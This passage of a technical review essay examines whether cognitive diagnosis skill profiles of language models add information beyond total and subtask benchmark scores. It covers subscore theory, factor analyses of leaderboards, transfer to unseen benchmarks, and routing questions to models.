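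Personality research shows how such a validation can fail. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, gave a 60-item questionnaire to 365 people and collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models. They tested whether the answers grouped into the six traits the questionnaire is meant to measure. The fit was mediocre for the people. For GPT-3.5 the analysis produced impossible correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 it found no solution. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer every time to some items, so the analysis could not be run. However, each set of about 400 came from a single model, so the answers varied because of random sampling, not because the test takers differed.

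If language models don't show the human structure, they may have a different stable structure or none at all. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) looked for a different one. Its five factors, which include deference, verbosity and guardedness, come from language models' answers to 240 candidate items and account for 31.2% of the variance. A standard criterion had suggested 19 factors, so five was chosen partly to give a solution that people could interpret.

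Researchers can also compare people and language models one question at a time, without assuming anything about prerequisites. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* compares learners with six chatbots in this way on a school chemistry test and a university entrance exam. Subject experts then examined the questions the analysis flagged. The same method could show which of the mathematics questions break the expected order, although six chatbots are a small sample to generalise from.

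### An order drawn from the language models' own answers

The links between skills in Arda and colleagues' study, such as the one from divisibility rules to dice rolls, are an attempt to find an order without a curriculum. Let $P(A\mid B)$ be the share of language models with skill A among those that have skill B. The researchers draw a link from A to B if

$$P(A\mid B)-P(B\mid A)>0.3$$

and the two skills are strongly associated, with an odds ratio above 10. The odds ratio divides the odds of having A among language models with B by the odds among those without it.

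The direction of a link follows from how common the two skills are. If $n_A$ language models have skill A, $n_B$ have skill B, and $n_{AB}$ have both, the difference equals $n_{AB}(1/n_B-1/n_A)$, which is positive only when A is more common. Every link therefore runs from an easier skill to a harder one, as Arda and colleagues acknowledge. Differences in overall strength between models can also produce a high odds ratio, even if neither skill depends on the other.

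The graph also changes with the mastery cut-off. The number of links falls from 391 at a cut-off of 0.4 to 209 at 0.6, and only 29 direct links appear at all three cut-offs. This count probably understates how much the graphs agree, because the researchers delete a direct link from skill A to skill C whenever another skill B lies between them. A small change in B can therefore make the direct link appear or vanish while A still comes before C.

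The comparison between model families avoids this problem because it uses the links before any deletions. For each pair of families among Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Phi, Arda and colleagues divided the number of shared links by the number found in at least one of the two. The results ranged from 0.09 to 0.31. Two families can share few links even if their skills have the same order of difficulty, because a link also requires that one skill be much more common than the other. If nearly every model in a family has both skills, no link can appear between them. The low overlap is therefore not clear support for Cui and colleagues' finding that language models share no common order.

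Answers collected once can't show whether one skill depends on another. Arda and colleagues suggest that skill-specific fine-tuning could test this. For example, a researcher could train a language model on divisibility rules alone and see whether it improves more at dice-roll problems than at unrelated problems of equal difficulty.

### Moving to an unseen benchmark

If a skill label means the same thing across benchmarks, mastery estimated on one should help predict answers on another. Arda and colleagues tested this by fitting their CDM to 8,231 items from MATH, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA, holding out all answers to MuSR and IFEval. The model's AUC was about 0.72 on new questions from familiar benchmarks, but 0.469 on the 1,292 questions from the two unseen benchmarks, which is slightly worse than guessing.

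They also used the profiles to choose, for each question, the language model with the highest predicted chance of success. The figures below are the shares of questions the chosen model answered correctly. "Strongest" means always choosing the model that did best on the training questions.

| Unseen benchmark | Questions | Random choice | Strongest | Choice by profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 756 | 0.415 | 0.467 | 0.470 |
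| IFEval | 536 | 0.437 | 0.731 | 0.410 |

On MuSR, using the profiles gave a lead of only about two questions over the strongest model, which is weak support for Arda and colleagues' description of the transfer as intact. The profiles did no harm there, but ranking models by total score would have worked as well. MuSR was also the easier case, because 82% of its skills occur in BIG-Bench Hard, which stayed in the training data.

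On IFEval, choosing models by their profiles scored 32 points lower than always choosing the strongest model. It also scored lower than choosing at random, but that difference is small enough to be chance. Missing skills explain only part of the poor result. Fifteen of the 100 skills had no training questions, so each model's values for them stayed at their random starting points, and the model with the highest prediction out of 3,811 could easily be one with a lucky starting value. But only 23% of the IFEval questions need any of these skills. If the chosen models had failed all of those questions and matched the strongest model on the rest, they would still have scored 0.56, which is higher than their actual score.

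The failure must therefore extend to questions whose skills did appear in training. Perhaps the labels group questions that need different abilities, so that keeping to a format in a mathematics problem is weak evidence of being able to keep to one in a letter. Or the labels may be sound, but the CDM's difficulty estimates for IFEval questions may be wrong, since it has to infer them from the questions' text. Refitting only the difficulties on answers to a few dozen IFEval questions, with the profiles fixed, could help to distinguish these explanations. Predictions should recover if difficulty was the problem.

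Skill estimates can carry over better between similar tests. Zhang and colleagues' estimates did so across three mathematics benchmarks, though the language models' overall strength may explain much of that. For a benchmark of a new kind, Arda and colleagues advise including some of its questions in the training data. Their test was easier than a real case in one respect, because they had defined the 100 skills using the text of all five benchmarks. With a benchmark published later, the analyst would have to match its questions to the existing skills or add new skills that no language model has yet answered questions about.

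## Whether profiles say more than total scores

An exam board can report a pupil's algebra score alongside the total. But if the test has only a few algebra questions, that subscore is noisy, and the total may be a better guide to how well the pupil knows algebra. A mastery profile is a list of such subscores, estimated in a more elaborate way, so the rule psychometricians use to decide whether a subscore is worth reporting also applies to profiles.

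### The rule for subscores

Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed comparing prediction errors. The target is the true subscore, the share of algebra questions a test taker would get right if the test had endlessly many of them. Someone who knew nothing about the test taker would predict the average, and the mean squared error would equal the variance of the true subscores. A predictor that correlates at $r$ with the true subscore removes a share $r^2$ of that error. For the observed subscore, this share is its reliability, the part of its variance that is not noise. For the total it is

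$$\rho^2\times R_{\text{total}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total, and $R_{\text{total}}$ is the total's reliability. A subscore has added value, as Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, states the rule, if its reliability is larger than this figure. Sinharay also shows how to check the difference with standard significance tests, since all these quantities are estimates.

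Here is the share of error removed when the subscore has a reliability of 0.80 and the total 0.95:

| True correlation | Subscore alone | Total alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

The total predicts algebra skill better than the subscore does at a correlation of 0.95, but worse at 0.85. The two predict equally well at about 0.92. The last column rests on the simplifying assumption that the total comes from other questions. It shows that even a subscore that predicts less well than the total can improve the prediction when combined with it. Haberman also considered such combinations, and some CDM methods resemble them. For example, when Arda and colleagues score a new language model, an answer about one skill also shifts the estimates of related skills.

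The number of questions matters as much as the correlation. If any two questions on a skill correlate at $c$, a subscore based on $n$ of them has reliability $nc/(1+(n-1)c)$. Suppose that $c$ is 0.2 and the total is perfectly reliable, which is nearly true on a benchmark with hundreds of questions. With three questions per skill, as in Kuang and colleagues' financial test, the reliability is 0.43, and the subscore estimates the skill better than the total does only if the skill's true correlation with the total is below 0.65. With 32 questions, the average in Liu and colleagues' first draft, the limit rises to 0.94. Language models can answer as many questions as people write, so a benchmark can include enough to justify separate scores even for closely related skills.

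### How much one dimension explains

Factor analysis is the usual way to study how closely abilities are related. It looks for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that would account for the correlations among many scores. A score's loading on a factor measures how strongly the score depends on that factor. With a single factor, the squared loading is the share of the score's variance that the factor explains.

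An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 language models, mostly of the GPT-3 generation, on 27 tasks. The tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and three factors explained 82% of the variance. The researchers interpreted these as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors correlated at only 0.22 to 0.51 with one another, and instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, a contrast that a total score would not show. However, the three-factor solution fitted poorly, and 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. The language-modelling factor also depends on tasks that measure how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and the Open LLM Leaderboard has no such tasks.

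Studies of that leaderboard found a stronger common dimension. Federiakin fitted one factor to the six benchmark scores of 1,543 language models. The factor explained 96% of the variance in BBH (a loading of 0.98) but 26% in MATH (a loading of 0.51). The low MATH loading is weak evidence that mathematics is a separate ability, because Federiakin analysed the log-odds of the scores. On that scale the average MATH score corresponds to 1.7%, and a score one standard deviation lower corresponds to 0.09%, or about one right answer in 1,324. Much of the variation in MATH is therefore between language models that solved almost nothing, and luck has a large effect on scores that low.

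Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted five factors to scores on 19 BBH subtasks. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the five explained together, and language models with more parameters scored higher on it. Kearns argues that this factor is largely a stand-in for size and proposes a model that includes size explicitly. Its three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14%. However, the dominant factor also broke up without size in the model. A version that left size out and converted the scores to log-odds gave 41%, 37% and 14%. Size also explains only part of what the subtasks have in common. After Kearns subtracted its effect, their average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

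Such percentages depend partly on the analyst's choices, because rotating the factors can spread a common dimension over several of them without changing the fit. Kearns therefore also hid one subtask at a time and tested how well each model predicted it. The model with the more even factors had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components, a simpler method whose first component always explained at least 73% of the variance. The improvement was not statistically significant, and one subtask, Temporal Sequences, accounts for 70% of it.

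Hardy and colleagues tested more directly whether one dimension is enough. They fitted six structures to samples of questions from the leaderboard's six benchmarks and predicted answers they had held out. Three of the structures are the most useful to compare:

| Structure | Each answer depends on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One general factor | Overall strength | 0.90 |
| Six unrelated factors | Strength on that benchmark | 0.95 |
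| Bifactor | Overall strength plus a separate factor for the benchmark | 0.95 |

A total score over all six benchmarks therefore leaves out information that helps predict answers, but six separate benchmark scores seem to capture most of it. More flexible structures, which let the benchmark factors correlate, predicted much worse, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.77. Some structures fitted well even when Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so good fit alone is weak evidence that the benchmark labels are meaningful.

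Three analyses found a contrast between IFEval's instruction-following tasks and MuSR's reasoning puzzles that differences in overall strength don't explain. Hardy and colleagues found that language models tested with a chat template were stronger on the IFEval factor and weaker on the MuSR factor. Federiakin found that the two benchmarks correlate negatively once the general factor is removed. Arda and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models did better on IFEval and worse on MuSR than their base versions. The three studies probably share many language models, so they are not independent, but they found the same contrast using different methods.

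*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, has the clearest example of two dimensions. Ai2 fitted multidimensional IRT to the answers of 100 language models on 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to test. It found two main abilities, general reasoning and safety, and found them again when it repeated the analysis. Averaging them would be a serious mistake, since a language model can be good at reasoning and still comply with harmful requests. But the five benchmarks that Arda and colleagues divided into 100 skills all correlated with the same reasoning ability, from 0.67 for MuSR to 0.94 for BBH. Narrower skills could explain some of the remaining variation, especially on MuSR and MATH, but some of it is noise.

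Ai2 also found that one benchmark can mix abilities. WildJailbreak's harmful prompts tracked safety, while its harmless ones, which test whether a language model refuses too often, were closer to general reasoning. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* estimates one ability per benchmark for 134 language models and then looks for factors among the eight abilities. The paper notes that a question that rewards two abilities at once could distort these factors. A Q-matrix can represent such questions.

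Looking for extra dimensions inside a single benchmark has been less successful. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports two- and three-dimensional IRT fits on 14 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and HumanEval. A standard check, $\hat R$, compares repeated runs of the estimation and should be very close to 1 if they agree. It was below 1.1 in only three of the 28 fits. Rotation may explain some of the disagreement, as it did for IRTNet. An analyst therefore can't expect a stable profile from such a fit, though these benchmarks may still have more than one dimension.

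Average mastery and accuracy have a rank correlation of 0.96, which Liu and colleagues regard as support for their profiles. The correlation suggests that the profiles capture overall strength correctly. But averaging removes the differences between skills, which a diagnosis is supposed to add to a total score. In the toy test, U and V have the same average mastery and the same accuracy, but opposite skills.

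### Why the range of language models matters

These studies mix very weak and very strong language models, which makes any common dimension look larger. If ability in a skill is the sum of overall strength (standard deviation 1) and an unrelated skill-specific part (standard deviation 0.4), it correlates with overall strength at 0.93. If the subscore's reliability is 0.80 and the total score's is 0.95, the total score removes 82% of the error in predicting ability in the skill, and the subscore removes 80%.

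If we compare only language models of similar strength, so that the standard deviation of overall strength is 0.3, and leave everything else unchanged, the total removes 23% of the error and the subscore removes 46%. Someone choosing between a few leading models may therefore benefit from a subscore that would add nothing across a whole leaderboard. The choice is also harder, because the models differ less while the noise stays the same.

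Total scores are least dependable for the top-ranked models. Hardy and colleagues ranked language models by their scores on a general factor, after adjusting for contributor and type of tuning. The overall order changed moderately from the leaderboard's, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

### What remains after controlling for scores

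Arda and colleagues most directly tested whether a skill profile adds to ordinary scores. Within each language model, they first compared mastery of each skill with accuracy on held-out questions for that skill. The average correlation was 0.73, but it could be high even if the profiles captured nothing distinctive about individual models. Some skills have easier questions than others, so a profile with the same values for every model could also correlate with accuracy.

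They then took one skill at a time and compared language models, using partial correlations to remove the effect of overall accuracy. If $m$ is mastery of a skill, $h$ is held-out accuracy on that skill and $t$ is overall accuracy on the training questions, the partial correlation is

$$r_{mh\cdot t}=\frac{r_{mh}-r_{mt}\,r_{ht}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{mt}^2)(1-r_{ht}^2)}}.$$

If mastery and held-out accuracy correlate at 0.7 with each other and each correlates at 0.8 with overall accuracy, their partial correlation controlling for overall accuracy is only 0.06/0.36 = 0.17.

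The calculation used the 41 skills with at least ten held-out questions. Arda and colleagues also made a comparison with shuffled skills. They kept the mastery values but randomly reassigned the held-out questions to skills within each benchmark. These are the averages:

| Scores controlled for | Real skills | Shuffled skills |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of five benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
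| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | Not reported |

The 0.35 shows that the profiles contain information beyond the total. Much of this information does not depend on the skill labels, since the value is still 0.22 when the skills are shuffled. For example, if a language model is better at IFEval than its total suggests, its mastery of one IFEval skill will help predict its answers to any IFEval question, whichever skill the question tests.

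Controlling for the five benchmark scores removes this effect. The correlation left after this, 0.135, is good evidence that the labels measure something narrower than a benchmark, but it is small, explaining less than 2% of the remaining variation.

The most damaging result is the one for subtasks, which are the benchmarks' own subdivisions, such as the seven subjects in MATH. Once an analyst knows a language model's accuracy on each of the 38 subtasks, its 100 mastery values hardly help to predict its accuracy on a skill. A table of 38 percentages, which requires no response model, therefore contains almost all of the information tested here. Language models may still have separate skills, because controlling for subtask accuracy also removes any genuine skill that coincides with a subtask. Some overlap between skills and subtasks was also likely, because the prompt for tagging each question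 included the name of its subtask.

Noise lowers all of these correlations. Haberman (2008), in *Subscores and Validity*, shows that adding a subscore to the total can't increase the explained variance in an outcome by more than the reliability of the part of the subscore that the total fails to predict. Noise in the outcome also limits the improvement. Suppose that among language models with equal totals, true accuracy on a skill has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If accuracy is measured with ten held-out questions of medium difficulty, luck adds a standard deviation of about 16 points, so even perfect mastery estimates would have a partial correlation of only 0.53 with measured accuracy.

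By that standard, 0.35 is a respectable result, but 0.021 is still close to zero. The ceiling would be lower after controlling for subtasks, because language models with the same 38 subtask scores differ less in their skills. The average could also hide a few skills that add something, and 59 skills had too few held-out questions to be included. A test set with dozens of new questions per skill would give a more conclusive answer.

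### Predicting individual answers

If a profile adds information beyond the total score, it should improve predictions of which questions a language model gets right. Arda and colleagues compared their neural CDM with two-parameter IRT and with IRTNet, which has no named skills. In one test they hid individual answers but trained the response models on other answers to the same questions, and in the other they hid entire questions.

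| Response model | Values per language model | AUC, familiar questions | AUC, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter IRT | 1 | 0.862 | Cannot predict |
| IRTNet | 1,024 | 0.817 | 0.754 |
| Neural CDM | 100 | 0.817 | 0.722 |

On familiar questions, IRT did much better than the CDM with only one ability per language model and about 23,000 parameters, compared with the CDM's 640,000. The main reason is that IRT estimates each question's difficulty and discrimination directly from the answers, which is impossible for new questions, while the CDM infers them from the text. Accurate item parameters helped more than the CDM's 100 skills did, but the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the skills. A test of their value would give both response models the same freedom to fit each question and vary only the number of abilities.

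In *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players*, a small student project at Stanford, Sattiraju gave seven language models 11,000 poker decisions and fitted response models with one ability or with several. When the skills were not specified in advance, the one-ability model predicted held-out answers best. When Sattiraju instead fixed a Q-matrix that assigned one skill to each question, every version predicted better than the one-ability model. The best version combined the correct action with a list of poker skills.

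The size of the improvement is misleading. The single-ability model's average log-likelihood per answer was −0.883, which corresponds to a probability of about 41% for the observed outcome. Predicting 50% every time would have done better, so the model must have been badly overfitted. The best Q-matrix reached 58%. Sattiraju also shuffled the skill labels for one of the Q-matrices and still got about half of the improvement in fit.

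Even the remaining advantage may have little to do with skill. A Q-matrix that sorted the questions only by their correct action (fold, check, call or bet) reached 55%. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest estimate of any language model on questions where calling was correct and the lowest on all the others, because it tended to call indiscriminately. A similar preference for certain answers produced the false skills on yes/no questions.

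Ai2 reports that BenchMIRT predicted 79% of held-out answers correctly. A simpler method, which assumed that a language model does about as well on each question as on the benchmark overall, predicted 70%. But the simpler method ignores question difficulty, so IRT with a single ability might have achieved much of the same gain. Ai2 also found that the plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking language models by their performance on randomly held-out questions.

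Arda and colleagues' results for new language models better isolate the profile's contribution to the predictions. Using each new model's own profile instead of an average one raised the AUC within a model only from 0.68 to 0.69. The improvement should have been much larger if the new models had distinctive strengths and weaknesses that the CDM could detect.

The CDM did better at predicting scores on whole benchmarks. Its predictions of accuracy on new MATH questions correlated at 0.977 with the actual figures, compared with 0.852 for IRTNet, and on IFEval the correlations were 0.966 and 0.718. These results show an advantage of named skills over unnamed dimensions, but they do not show an advantage over ordinary scores, because Arda and colleagues did not include the obvious baseline, each language model's accuracy on the other questions from the same benchmark.

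### Choosing a language model for each question

Routing means sending each question to the language model most likely to answer it well. It is a practical test of profiles because total scores rank the models the same way for every question. Arda and colleagues used their CDM to pick one of 3,811 language models for each of 1,905 held-out questions. The chosen model was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 61.6% for always using the model that did best on the training questions and 40.5% for picking at random.

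Two other methods also chose a language model for each question. IRTNet reached 63.1%. A nearest-neighbour method, which picks the model that did best on the ten training questions with the most similar text, reached 62.1%. Retraining the CDM changed its result very little, with a standard deviation of 0.34 points over three runs. When the router could name ten models instead of one, the nearest-neighbour method was slightly better, with at least one of the ten answering correctly on 89.0% of questions compared with 87.5%.

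The breakdown by benchmark shows where the gain came from. The IRT column also represents only the language model with the highest estimated ability.

| Benchmark | Questions | Strongest in training | Highest IRT ability | Choice by profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 264 | 37.5% | 53.0% | 54.2% |
| BBH | 1,159 | 71.6% | 69.0% | 73.5% |
| GPQA | 246 | 37.0% | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| MuSR | 136 | 52.9% | 41.9% | 54.4% |
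| IFEval | 100 | 81.0% | 68.0% | 82.0% |
| All | 1,905 | 61.6% | 61.1% | 65.7% |

Using the profiles gave 78 more correct answers than the strongest model, 44 of them on MATH, where that model was weak. Most of this weakness can be avoided without a profile. Using the top IRT model for MATH and GPQA and the strongest training model for everything else would have scored 64.1%, achieving about 60% of the profiles' improvement with only two language models and the benchmark's name. This calculation picks the better model with hindsight, but a 15-point gap on MATH would have been obvious from the training questions.

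Arda and colleagues did not compare their router with one that uses benchmark or subtask scores. Such a router would pick the language model with the best score on the relevant subtask, and it could choose from all 3,811 models instead of two. The nearest-neighbour method is the closest substitute, but it scores each model on only ten questions, so many models tie for first place. A subtask score would often use far more questions. Because the profiles added almost nothing once the partial correlations controlled for subtask accuracy, a router based on subtask scores is the baseline most likely to match the profile-based one.

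One result does favour finer skills. When Arda and colleagues increased the number of skills from 50 to 500, routing accuracy rose from 64.0% to 67.6%, though the AUC stayed the same. The rise is large compared with the variation between training runs, but they ran each setting only once. The result suggests that narrow groups of questions help identify the best language model, whether or not those groups correspond to skills.

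Routing can also save money. In a second experiment, the router chose the cheapest language model whose predicted chance of success was above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, it matched the strongest model's accuracy almost exactly at 25% of its computing cost. With 0.95, it was 3.7 points more accurate at 37% of the cost. The nearest-neighbour method was more accurate when the budget was very low but never quite matched the strongest model. The experiment did not compare routing with always using one good smaller model. The strongest model has 78 billion parameters, and one a quarter of that size would cost roughly a quarter as much to run, so some of the saving may not require routing.

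Arda and colleagues also support routing by reporting that, on 723 of the 1,905 questions, at least one language model with no more than 13 billion parameters was right when the strongest model was wrong. The strongest model was wrong on only about 732 questions, so for nearly every question it missed, at least one small model was right. Luck alone could produce this result. If a thousand small models each had an independent 1% chance of answering a question correctly, at least one would almost certainly do so. The figure doesn't measure how often anyone could have known in advance which small model to choose.

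The gains also depend on having training questions from the same benchmark, as the failed transfer to IFEval showed.

### What a list of skills is still good for

A profile can help developers improve a language model as well as predict its answers. IRTNet predicts answers to new questions better than the CDM does, but a developer can do little with the knowledge that a model is weak on dimension 417. Named skills can at least suggest what to fix. A language model acting as judge gave Arda and colleagues' skill descriptions an average clarity score of 4.07, close to the 4.14 it gave the Common Core, the standards that many American schools use for mathematics. However, clear names are useful only if they fit the questions, and the annotators rejected about one in six of the skill assignments they checked.

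Unlike a subtask score, a skill estimate can also combine evidence from several benchmarks, such as a language model's trouble with algebra in both MATH and GPQA. In practice, though, one benchmark often supplies most of a skill's questions, so the estimate is close to a score on part of that benchmark. Arda and colleagues' quadratic formula skill covers 451 questions, of which 429 come from MATH. In the three other examples they print, the main benchmark supplies between 91% and 99% of the questions.

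The Q-matrix may be more useful here than the profiles. MATH and IFEval together cover 87 of its 100 skills, GPQA raises the total to 98, and BBH's 5,761 questions add only one more. A benchmark builder could use such a table to decide which questions to write next, although this count treats a skill as covered even if only one question requires it.

The strongest practical argument for profiles is that they could guide training. Zhang and colleagues object that a single score gives developers too little guidance for improving particular abilities, which is clearly true of a total. An experiment could test whether a CDM gives better guidance than accuracy by topic. A developer could train several copies of a language model on equal amounts of extra data, choosing the data by lowest estimated mastery for one copy, by lowest subtask accuracy for another, and at random for a third. Testing the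 copies on new questions would then show which choice helped most. The developer should check the answer format beforehand, because a low estimate caused by a tendency to give one answer would lead to the wrong training data.
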